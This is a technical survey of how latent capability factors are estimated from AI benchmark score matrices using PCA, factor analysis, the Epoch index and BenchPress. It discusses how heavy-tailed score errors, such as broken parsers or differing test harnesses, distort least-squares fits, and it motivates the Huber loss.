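# Robust estimation of latent capability factors from AI benchmark scores with the Huber loss

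## Benchmark score matrices and the factor model

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A public leaderboard may list hundreds of models against a dozen benchmarks. Researchers often compress such a table into one to three capability factors, which are unobserved quantities, such as general capability, that move the scores on many benchmarks together. They usually do this by least squares or standard factor analysis. Both methods work with squares of the scores, so one very large error can count for more than many small ones, and a few badly wrong scores can make the estimated factors unreliable. Statisticians who work with economic and financial data have the same problem, and one of their remedies is to replace the squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small misfits and only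 linearly for large ones. No published work seems to apply this remedy to AI benchmark scores, so any claim about how it would behave there is an inference from other kinds of data.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists several ways in which a single benchmark score can mislead. A model may have seen the test questions in training, annotators may have marked the wrong answer as correct, and companies may report their results selectively. Kearns argues that, even without correcting these errors, combining many separate measurements should improve the estimate of a capability by the law of large numbers. This works well when the errors are moderate and roughly independent, but less well when one of them is very large. If one score out of twelve is off by a hundred points, the average is off by more than eight.

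### The score matrix

A score matrix has one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. Let $T$ be the number of models, $N$ the number of benchmarks, and $y_{it}$ the score of model $t$ on benchmark $i$. This notation comes from econometrics, where $t$ indexes months or days and $i$ indexes economic series.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, builds a score matrix from a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Dropping models and benchmarks with few scores leaves 421 rows and 12 columns, where each row is a base model at one reasoning or effort setting. Only 96 rows have scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks also use different units. Most report accuracy as a fraction, one includes a penalty for hallucinated answers, and one is an Elo rating based on judges' comparisons of pairs of model outputs. Zhu therefore standardises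 each benchmark by subtracting its mean over the models and dividing by its standard deviation. From here on, $y_{it}$ is a standardised score, so zero is the benchmark's average.

### Loadings, factor scores and errors

With one factor, the model writes each score as a product plus a remainder:

$$y_{it} = l_i f_t + e_{it}.$$

The factor score $f_t$ is the value of the factor for model $t$, and the loading $l_i$ measures how strongly scores on benchmark $i$ depend on the factor. Their product is the common component of the benchmark score, and the remainder $e_{it}$ is the idiosyncratic error.

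Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and a model has a factor score of 1.5. The common component is 1.35, so if the model scores 1.10, the error is −0.25. If a broken answer parser records a score of −3 instead, the error is −4.35. Both errors enter the equation in the same way and differ only in size. Idiosyncratic errors can also reflect real ability. A model that its developers tuned for command-line work may score above its common component on a command-line benchmark because it is better at that work.

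With $r$ factors, each benchmark has $r$ loadings and each model has $r$ factor scores:

$$y_{it} = l_{i1}f_{t1} + \dots + l_{ir}f_{tr} + e_{it} = l_i^\top f_t + e_{it}, \qquad Y = FL^\top + E.$$

Here $Y$ is the $T \times N$ score matrix, $F$ holds the factor scores ($T \times r$), $L$ the loadings ($N \times r$) and $E$ the errors. Zhu's complete rows contain 96 × 12 = 1,152 scores, which a one-factor model compresses to 108 numbers and a three-factor model to 324.

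The classical version of the model assumes that errors on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. Economists usually allow weak correlation and call the result an approximate factor model. Benchmark data probably need this looser version, since Zhu's twelve columns include two variants of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and the errors on the two are probably correlated. Barigozzi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series*, shows that under the looser version, the common component can be separated from the errors only in the limit as the number of columns grows. Shared variation keeps growing as columns are added, while local correlations among errors stay bounded, and the separation depends on this growing gap. Twelve benchmarks are far from that limit, so a strong local correlation could be mistaken for a small factor.

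### Sign, scale and rotation

Even a table without errors would not uniquely determine the loadings and the factor scores. Doubling every loading and halving every factor score leaves each product unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both.

With two or more factors, the loadings are also determined only up to rotation. For example, a coding benchmark might have loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on two factors, and a knowledge benchmark loadings of 0.2 and 0.8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.71 and 0.42 for the coding benchmark and 0.71 and −0.42 for the knowledge benchmark. This replaces what seemed to be a coding factor and a knowledge factor with a general factor, on which both benchmarks load equally, and a contrast between the two skills. Rotating the factor scores in the same way leaves the common components unchanged, so the benchmark scores fit both descriptions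 equally well.

In general, any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $K$ gives an equivalent solution, with loadings $LK$ and factor scores $F(K^\top)^{-1}$, because

$$F(K^\top)^{-1}(LK)^\top = FL^\top.$$

Since $K$ has $r^2$ free entries, a unique solution needs $r^2$ restrictions. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Huber Principal Component Analysis for Large-dimensional Factor Models*, impose these:

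$$\tfrac{1}{N}L^\top L = I_r, \qquad \tfrac{1}{T}F^\top F \ \text{diagonal, with entries in decreasing order.}$$

The left-hand condition sets the scale and makes the columns of loadings orthogonal, which imposes $r(r+1)/2$ restrictions. Barigozzi points out that this condition alone leaves the rotation undetermined. The diagonal condition imposes the other $r(r-1)/2$ restrictions by selecting the rotation in which the factor scores are uncorrelated across models. For three factors, the two conditions impose six and three restrictions, nine in total. The diagonal entries must be distinct, because two factors of equal variance could still be rotated into each other.

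The sign of each factor is still undetermined, so Zhu orients every factor to correlate positively with a model's mean standardised score. Another common convention swaps the roles of $L$ and $F$, which only rescales the result.

The normalisation is only a convention, so uncorrelated factor scores under it are not evidence that the underlying abilities of AI models are uncorrelated. Zhu uses a rotation that lets the factors correlate. The common component $FL^\top$ and the spaces spanned by the columns of $L$ and of $F$ are the same for every choice of $K$, so He and colleagues judge an estimator by its error in the common component and by the distance between an estimated space and the true one.

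### PCA as a least-squares fit

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the rows of a table vary most. It gives the same factors as choosing $L$ and $F$ to minimise the sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_{it} - l_i^\top f_t\right)^2,$$

and the proof takes three steps. Let $y_t$ be the column of $N$ scores that belong to model $t$.

1. Hold the loadings fixed. The best factor scores for model $t$ then come from an ordinary regression of its scores on the loadings. Because $L^\top L = N I_r$, the answer is $f_t = L^\top y_t / N$.
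2. Put this back into the sum. The squared error of model $t$ becomes $y_t^\top y_t - \tfrac{1}{N}\, y_t^\top L L^\top y_t$. Only the subtracted term depends on $L$, so minimising the total means maximising $\mathrm{tr}(L^\top S L)$, where $S = \tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t y_t y_t^\top$ is the sample covariance matrix of the benchmarks.
3. Under the constraint on $L$, the maximum lies at $\sqrt{N}$ times the $r$ eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues.

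These are the PCA estimates in the form given in *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning* (Fan, Li and Liao, 2020). No table of rank $r$ is closer to $Y$ in squared distance than the product of the estimated factor scores and loadings.

For standardised scores, $S$ is the correlation matrix of the benchmarks and its eigenvalues add up to $N$. On Zhu's twelve benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue is 9.53 and the next is 0.91. The first component therefore accounts for 9.53/12, or 79.4%, of the total variance.

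PCA uses the table only to compute $S$ and, at the end, to project each row onto the loadings. Each entry of $S$ is the product of two scores, averaged over models. A single standardised score of 10 therefore adds 100 to a sum of squares whose terms average about 1.

### Factor analysis proper

People often use "PCA" and "factor analysis" as if they were the same thing. Factor analysis in the strict sense starts from a model of the covariance matrix,

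$$\Sigma = L\Phi L^\top + \Psi,$$

where $\Phi$ is the covariance matrix of the factors and $\Psi$ is diagonal, with a separate error variance $\psi_i$ for each benchmark. The analyst estimates these variances along with the loadings, usually by maximum likelihood under a normal distribution. Bai and Li (2012), in *Statistical analysis of factor models of high dimension*, state the link to PCA: force all the error variances to be equal, treat the factor scores as parameters too, and the maximum-likelihood fit is PCA.

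The difference is easiest to see in the factor scores. With one factor and known loadings, the two estimates for model $t$ are

$$\hat f_t^{\,\mathrm{PCA}} = \frac{\sum_i l_i\, y_{it}}{\sum_i l_i^2}, \qquad \hat f_t^{\,\mathrm{FA}} = \frac{\sum_i (l_i/\psi_i)\, y_{it}}{\sum_i l_i^2/\psi_i}.$$

The second is the generalised least-squares version, and there are others. If two benchmarks have equal loadings but one has four times the error variance, factor analysis gives the noisier one a quarter of the other's weight, while PCA weights them equally.

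The loadings differ as well. A principal component captures both the variance that benchmarks share and the variance specific to a single benchmark, which is why Zhu prefers factor analysis for asking what a benchmark measures. Kearns objects that capability models built on PCA ignore measurement error. That seems slightly too strong, since the least-squares fit leaves a residual in every cell, but the fit doesn't allow for some benchmarks being noisier than others.

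This matters more when the number of benchmarks, $N$, is small. Bai and Li note that with $N$ fixed, the PCA loadings are inconsistent unless the error variances are equal, so adding more models does not remove the bias. When $N$ is large, the two methods give nearly the same factors, and Fan and colleagues call the difference asymptotically negligible. A table with twelve benchmarks is presumably closer to the fixed-$N$ case.

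Switching from PCA to factor analysis does not solve the problem of wrong scores. The likelihood that Bai and Li maximise depends on the data only through the sample covariance matrix $S$, which a single absurd score can distort. Such a score would also tend to inflate the estimated error variance of its benchmark. Factor analysis would then give that benchmark less weight for every model, including those whose scores on it are correct.

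### Moments and heavy tails

The damage depends on how often very large errors occur, which statisticians describe with moments. The moment of order $k$ of an error $e$ is the average of $|e|^k$. For an error with mean zero, the moment of order two is the variance. Higher orders put more weight on rare, large values, and if the moment of order $k$ is finite, so are all the lower ones. A moment is bounded if it stays below the same finite cap for every model and benchmark.

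A normal distribution has finite moments of every order, and its fourth moment is three times the square of its variance. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also symmetric and bell-shaped, but far from the centre its density shrinks only like $|x|^{-4}$. The average of $|x|^k$ therefore depends on an integral of $|x|^{k-4}$, which converges only for $k$ below 3. So the variance is finite, but the third absolute moment and the fourth moment are infinite. Errors like these are called heavy-tailed because very large values are far more frequent than under a normal distribution. The table below gives the expected number of errors beyond a given size among 1,152 scores when both distributions have the same standard deviation.

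| Size of error | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| over 3 standard deviations | 3.1 | 16 |
| over 5 standard deviations | 0.0007 | 3.7 |
| over 10 standard deviations | practically 0 | 0.5 |

The fourth moment matters for PCA because $S$ consists of averages of squares and products, and the variance of a squared error depends on the error's fourth moment. Barigozzi's theory of PCA assumes finite fourth moments for the errors, and an earlier standard treatment by Jushan Bai assumes finite eighth moments. The t distribution with three degrees of freedom fails both conditions but has a finite variance, which makes it a natural test case for robust methods. The simulations by He and colleagues use a multivariate version of it, along with a distribution with infinite variance. In the multivariate t, one random scale multiplies all the errors in a row, so large errors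 tend to occur together for one model on many benchmarks, whereas a mistyped score affects only one entry.

Accuracy scores also lie between 0 and 1, so all moments of their errors are finite. For benchmarks, the practical issue is therefore how large the higher moments are. Suppose 99% of errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the other 1% have size 10. The variance rises from 1 to 1.99, and the fourth moment rises from 3 to about 103. The fourth moment is still finite, so the condition for PCA holds, but with only 96 models to average over, the entries of $S$ could be far from their true values.

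## How capability factors are extracted from benchmark scores today

Researchers have fitted factor models to language-model scores since about 2023, when enough models had results on the same tests. They report anywhere from one to eight factors, though their methods differ less than this range suggests. The main fits all either minimise squared errors or work from ordinary covariances or correlations, so none uses a loss designed to limit the weight of very large errors.

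### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, took their scores from HELM, a benchmark suite that runs many models on the same tasks. They kept 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, so a model that did well on one task tended to do well on others. They settled on three factors using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, estimated the loadings by maximum likelihood, and rotated the factors so that they could correlate. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, for a total of 82% when summed before rounding.

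The sample is very small for maximum likelihood, which needs an invertible covariance matrix; 29 rows are only just enough for 27 columns. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, compared with the common rule of thumb of at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It put all but two of the tasks in the same groups as before.

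The data can contain a general factor even when the analysis finds three factors. The largest eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is at least $1 + (N-1)\bar r$, where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them. For these 27 tasks the bound is 15.6, so the first principal component of the same data would explain at least 58% of the variance. Rotation spreads this shared variance over the three factors.

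*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies PCA without rotation to the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explain about 97%. The paper describes the first as general capability, the second as reasoning (with an emphasis on mathematics and code), and the third as programming. Since PCA factor scores are weighted sums of benchmark scores, an error in one benchmark score changes each factor score by the error times that benchmark's weight.

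Also in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. According to Kearns, their main factor explains 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81, and a second, narrower factor covers reading, writing and domain knowledge. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) instead reports a single factor that explains 85%. The lower figure is probably right for this study, because a factor's share of the variance is its average squared loading, and 0.81 squared is 0.656. The 85% may come from a paper by Ilić alone, to which Ruan and colleagues attribute it.

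Such percentages also depend on the estimator. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data was 0.73, so the first principal component of the same table would explain at least 75% of the variance. Most of the gap between their 65.6% and the 80% of Ruan and colleagues therefore comes from the difference in method.

Kearns asks whether the dominant factor measures capability or just the size of the model. He uses scores for 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Kearns compares an ordinary factor analysis with a version in which the factors depend on the logarithm of the parameter count. The second version fits better on indices that penalise complexity, and in that version the dominant factor disappears. However, Ilić and Gignac's factor seems to be more than a proxy for size, because parameter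 count explained only 25% of its variance. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, though, since it leaves out the amount of training data.

### Eight factors or one

Two more recent studies use principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis that models only the variance that benchmarks share.

1. Compute the correlation matrix of the benchmarks.
2. Replace each 1 on the diagonal with an estimate of the benchmark's communality, the part of its variance that the factors explain.
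3. Take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, as the loadings.
4. Recompute each communality as the sum of the benchmark's squared loadings, and return to step 2 until the values settle.

The result minimises the squared differences between the observed correlations and those that the factors imply.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 60 models and 44 tasks and kept eight factors. The tasks range from sentiment classification to graduate-level science, and a language model graded the 19 that call for free text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm whose leaderboard Zhu also used. It found one factor, which explains 75% of the variance,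 and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76 on it.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Ten benchmarks that are all meant to measure "intelligence" are less likely to reveal separate skills than 44 mixed tasks are. The rule for counting factors probably explains some of the rest. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1 and checked that these explained at least 85% of the variance. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns typically has a largest eigenvalue above 3, so a cutoff of 1 can keep factors that reflect only noise. Some of the eight factors look weak. For example, no task has a loading above 0.38 on the factor labelled social and ethical judgment.

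| Study | Models × benchmarks | Estimator | Loss or error model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | Maximum-likelihood factor analysis | Normal likelihood | Three factors, 82% of variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 × 8 | PCA | Squared residuals | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | Misfit to the covariance matrix | General factor, 65.6%, and a narrower one |
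| Kearns | 4,395 × 19 | Factor analysis with and without model size | Normal errors | Dominant factor that tracks model size |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44 | Principal axis factoring | Squared differences between correlations | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 × 10 | Principal axis factoring | Squared differences between correlations | One factor, 75% of variance |

### Does principal axis factoring resist outliers?

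Maimon and colleagues prefer principal axis factoring to PCA partly because they consider it more robust to outliers. They argue that it treats variance unique to one task as noise, so that variance cannot distort the factors. Step 2 does remove benchmark-specific variance from the diagonal of the correlation matrix, but a wrong score also changes the off-diagonal correlations, which the method fits.

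A single wrong score can sharply lower a benchmark's loading. In an example with 60 models and 12 benchmarks, where any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, principal axis factoring gives every benchmark a loading of 0.89. A broken answer parser then records a zero on one benchmark for a strong model that scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on all the others. That benchmark has a mean accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points, so the zero is 10 standard deviations below the mean. The benchmark's correlation with each of the others falls from 0.80 to 0.32, and its loading falls from 0.89 to 0.36. With PCA the loading falls by a similar amount, from 0.90 to 0.39, so principal axis factoring offers no real protection here. The other eleven loadings barely change under either method.

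The distortion is worse if the parser fails on two benchmarks for the same model. The correlation between those two benchmarks rises to 0.92, while their correlations with the other ten stay at 0.32. The error is now shared variance, which is what the method extracts. The second-largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix rises from 0.2 to 1.6, so the rule that keeps eigenvalues above 1 would add a second factor caused only by the two wrong scores.

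The stability tests by Maimon and colleagues are not evidence that principal axis factoring handles outliers better than PCA, because they did not include inserting wrong scores. Maimon and colleagues changed the number of factors, left out tasks one at a time and refitted on random subsets of models. PCA's results changed less than those of principal axis factoring, which they count against PCA as insensitivity.

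They also looked for outlying models with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a model's scores lie from the average after allowing for correlations. No squared distance exceeded their cutoff, which is about 72 for 44 tasks. They define the distance with the sample mean and covariance. If that sample includes the model under test, the squared distance cannot exceed $(T-1)^2/T$, or about 58 for 60 models. In that case the check could not have flagged any model, because an extreme model inflates the covariance used to calculate its distance.

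One of their factors, for truthful and instruction-following text, depends heavily on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on it. The squares of the 60 standardised factor scores add up to about 60, and this model contributes 27, almost half of the factor's variance. That score could reflect a real strength of the model. It is also somewhat reassuring that all eight factors came back with little rotation in five refits that each left out a random 30% of the models, since there is an 83% chance that at least one refit excluded Gemini 1.5 Pro.

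### The Epoch index: one factor inside a sigmoid

All the methods described so far need a complete or nearly complete table of scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach. The published index rescales the paper's axis and uses newer data, so the capability values in the paper are not index values.

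Let $s_{it}$ be the raw score of model $t$ on benchmark $i$, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The model is

$$s_{it} \approx \sigma\big(l_i (f_t - d_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $f_t$ is the model's capability, $d_i$ the benchmark's difficulty and $l_i$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise as capability increases. Applying the logit, $\log(s/(1-s))$, which is the inverse of the sigmoid, turns the right-hand side into $l_i f_t - l_i d_i$. This is a one-factor model with loading $l_i$ and a constant $-l_i d_i$ for each benchmark.

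Ho and colleagues fit it in four steps.

1. They combine Epoch's own test results with scores from outside sources and drop models with three or fewer benchmarks. This leaves 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the cells. Where a model has results under several evaluation settings, they keep the highest.
2. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1 as a starting point.
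3. They minimise the sum of squared errors over the set $\Omega$ of cells that have a score, plus a penalty on large parameter values:

$$\sum_{(t,i)\in\Omega}\Big(s_{it} - \sigma\big(l_i(f_t-d_i)\big)\Big)^2 + 0.1\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the penalised parameters.

4. They fix the scale. As in any factor model the scale is arbitrary, and here the zero point is too, because adding a constant to all capabilities and difficulties changes no prediction. They therefore give WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

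This leaves 253 free parameters, with about five scores per parameter. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, respectively.

The rule of keeping the highest score removes scores that are wrongly low and preserves scores that are wrongly high, so the remaining errors are probably biased upwards.

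Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no residual can exceed 1, but a single large residual can still add a lot to the sum of squares. The average squared residual of the fit is 0.0098, so one residual of 0.9 adds as much as 83 average scores. The pull of a residual on a model's estimated capability also depends on the slope of the curve, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 where the predicted score is 50% and 0.01 where it is 99%. A false zero on a test where the model should score near 99% therefore pulls only weakly on its capability, at least near the right solution. A residual of the same size would pull about 25 times as hard where the predicted score is 50%, but residuals there cannot exceed 0.5.

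Ho and colleagues checked the fit in several ways. A straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fits about as well as the sigmoid ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864), and changing the anchor benchmark has little effect on the estimates. Including models with fewer scores produced more implausibly high or low capability estimates, as one would expect if these models have few other scores to offset an odd one. All of the checks use the squared loss, even though their tests of whether the residuals are normally distributed gave conflicting results.

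### BenchPress: two factors by alternating least squares

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress to predict a model's missing benchmark scores. It uses a much wider table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells. They collected the scores from release posts, technical reports and leaderboards in May 2026, and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8.

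1. Take the logit of every percentage score, after moving scores of 0 and 100 slightly inwards, and leave ratings such as Elo as they are. Standardise each benchmark and call the result $x_{it}$.
2. Subtract the model's mean and the benchmark's mean, and add back the overall mean: $r_{it} = x_{it} - \bar x_{t\cdot} - \bar x_{\cdot i} + \bar x$.
3. Choose two factor scores per model and two loadings per benchmark to minimise

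$$\sum_{(t,i)\in\Omega}\left(r_{it} - l_i^\top f_t\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert F\rVert^2 + \lVert L\rVert^2\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

4. Solve this by alternation. As in PCA, fixed loadings leave a small regression for each model, here with a penalty and only over the set $\Omega_t$ of benchmarks for which model $t$ has scores:

$$f_t = \Big(\sum_{i\in\Omega_t} l_i l_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in\Omega_t} l_i\, r_{it}.$$

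The same formula with the roles exchanged then updates the loadings. Repeat, and average the result over several random starting points.

5. Add the means back and undo the standardisation and the logit.

Iterative Huber regression, a robust method from econometrics, uses the same alternation as step 4 but fits each small regression with the Huber loss instead of the squared loss.

Two analyses support two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores, filled in the table with matrix completions of different ranks, and found the smallest error on the hidden scores at rank 2. This held for raw scores and logits and, on the logit scale, for predicting newer models from older ones. They also took blocks of the table without gaps and found that two components explain between 91% and 98% of the variance in each. This is weaker evidence than the hidden-score test because the blocks are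 tiny. One has 13 benchmarks but only 6 models, so after centring only five components share the variance.

BenchPress predicts each model's scores from three numbers, the model's mean standardised score and two factor scores. Standardised benchmarks have a mean of zero, so the only offset that matters in step 2 is the model's own mean. That mean already captures most of general capability. In BenchPress's factor analysis of the completed table, the first factor has positive loadings on all 133 benchmarks and a rank correlation of 0.89 with the model's mean standardised score. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from competition mathematics and web search by agents.

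A wrong score can distort the data before the regressions begin. In a benchmark with 20 scores, about the average for this table, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 12 points, a false zero lies about 4 standard deviations below the mean. If step 1 moves it to 0.1%, its logit is −6.9, about 14 standard deviations below the mean on the logit scale. Standardising then divides every score by a standard deviation that the false zero has inflated. The false zero becomes −4.2, which looks less extreme, but the other 19 scores shrink to about 30% of their proper spread.

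BenchPress predicts the hidden half of each model's scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because the prediction errors are heavy-tailed and a few large misses would dominate a mean. The same reasoning would apply to the fit, but they keep the squared loss there. They tried one transform that limits outliers, which replaces each score with its rank within the benchmark, so a false zero only ranks last. The median error was 4.66 points, against 4.63 for the logit at the same penalty. A rank transform discards the distances between scores, but this result suggests that some protection against outliers would reduce accuracy very little on typical cells.

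### What depends on the factors

People use these capability estimates to rank models. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the ten best models of late 2025 lie within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. These gaps are small enough that one wrong score can change a model's rank. Suppose a model has seven scores, which is about the average number, all on benchmarks with a slope of 2 where it should get 50%. If one score is a false zero and the benchmark parameters stay fixed, the model's estimated capability drops by 0.14 units, equal to about three months of progress at the frontier.

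The trend looks steadier. When Ho and colleagues re-estimated it a hundred times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. However, the trend uses only models that set a record when they came out, so a model with a wrongly high score can enter the series and keep a correctly scored successor out. Randomly dropping benchmarks only partly tests for this, because most of the reduced datasets would still contain the wrong score.

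The same series is used to estimate algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. The central estimate is a factor of six, with a range from 1 to 50. It depends on the slope of capability against training compute in three Llama families of four models each. Because each line is fitted to only four points, misestimating one model's capability can change the slope considerably.

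Ho and colleagues also test whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, it usually detects a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raises a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. Noise had a larger effect than anything else they varied. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. The simulated noise is normally distributed. Heavy-tailed noise would probably make false alarms more common, but Ho and colleagues did not test this. In the real data, they find a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just under their threshold of 2.

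Factor models also help people choose which evaluations to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that five benchmarks are enough to predict the rest of a model's public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This could save a developer thousands of dollars per model, but the predictions then depend heavily on each of the five scores.

Maimon and colleagues propose something similar with 12 tasks, from which they estimate all eight factor scores by least squares. They suggest using large reconstruction errors to flag models that do not fit the factor space. A check on those same 12 tasks would mostly miss a wrong score, because the estimated skill profile would shift to fit it. With 12 observations and 8 coefficients, a fitted value moves on average by 8/12, or two thirds, of any error in the corresponding score, which leaves only one third in the residual.

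## How large the errors in benchmark scores are, and how they are distributed

Most errors in benchmark scores are a few points and arise because a test has a limited number of questions and models answer differently from one run to the next. Some errors are about ten times as large, usually because of different test software, a failed answer parser, or results that share a name but measure different things. This mixture of small and large errors matters more to a least-squares factor fit than the average error size.

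### Questions and repeated runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of random error. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have given a different score. Prediction noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another run. Let $A$ be the result on one question (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), $x$ the question and $\epsilon$ the randomness in the answer. The variance of $A$ is then the sum of the two:

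$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big)}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

For a true score $p$ and $n$ independent questions, the total standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a score of 50%, this is about 4 points on the 164 questions of HumanEval, a coding test. It falls to 2.2 points with 500 questions and rises to 9.1 points with 30.

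The formula understates the standard error if questions resemble each other. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that results on some questions stay correlated even after accounting for the models' abilities. Suppose 500 questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group. The variance is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$ times as large, so the standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.3 points.

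However, part of the data noise does not harm a factor fit. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every model's score, and standardising the benchmark removes this common shift. Wang compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. It would be twice as large if the scores were independent, so about half the variance is shared. The part specific to one model therefore has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points on 500 questions, instead of 2.2.

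Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured prediction noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results to it. They ran each combination ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which should in theory make runs identical. These figures are consistent with the 1 to 3 points between runs that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite from earlier work.

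Scores on single tasks vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. An early mistake can change the rest of a run. If each task's score were independently 0.80 or 0.10 with equal probability, the overall score would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks, but 7.8 points on one with 20.

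Averaging over many tasks also makes the errors approximately normal, by the central limit theorem. Bjarnason and colleagues applied a normality test to each of their twelve groups of ten runs, and eleven passed. This is some evidence of light tails, but ten runs are too few to reveal rare failures. A fault that spoils 1% of runs would appear in a group of ten less than 10% of the time. None of the 120 runs collapsed, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5%. Each group also used the same software throughout, whereas a public score matrix combines results from many teams.

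### Test software and settings

The choice of test software can change a score by much more than the noise between runs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 LLaMA 65B scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, depending on the program that ran it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that the choice of program changes scores by over 5 points in some cases.

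The scaffold can matter even more for agents. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. This 28.6-point difference is about 19 times the standard deviation between runs. Another coding model, DeepSWE-preview, dropped from 34.4% to 19.2% on the elaborate scaffold when only the temperature changed, while Devstral-2's score barely changed with temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite studies in which changes to the spacing, punctuation or order of examples in a prompt shifted scores substantially.

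An analyst could avoid many of these errors by comparing only results with the same settings, but the settings are often not reported. Batzner and colleagues built a public repository of results for 22,235 models in 31 formats. On average across the formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in *Frontier Lag*. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off. They also roughly estimate how much of its score a model keeps under weaker conditions, such as 69% for a change in tools and 53% for a change in scaffold. Each comparison also changes the model, so the true effects could be quite different.

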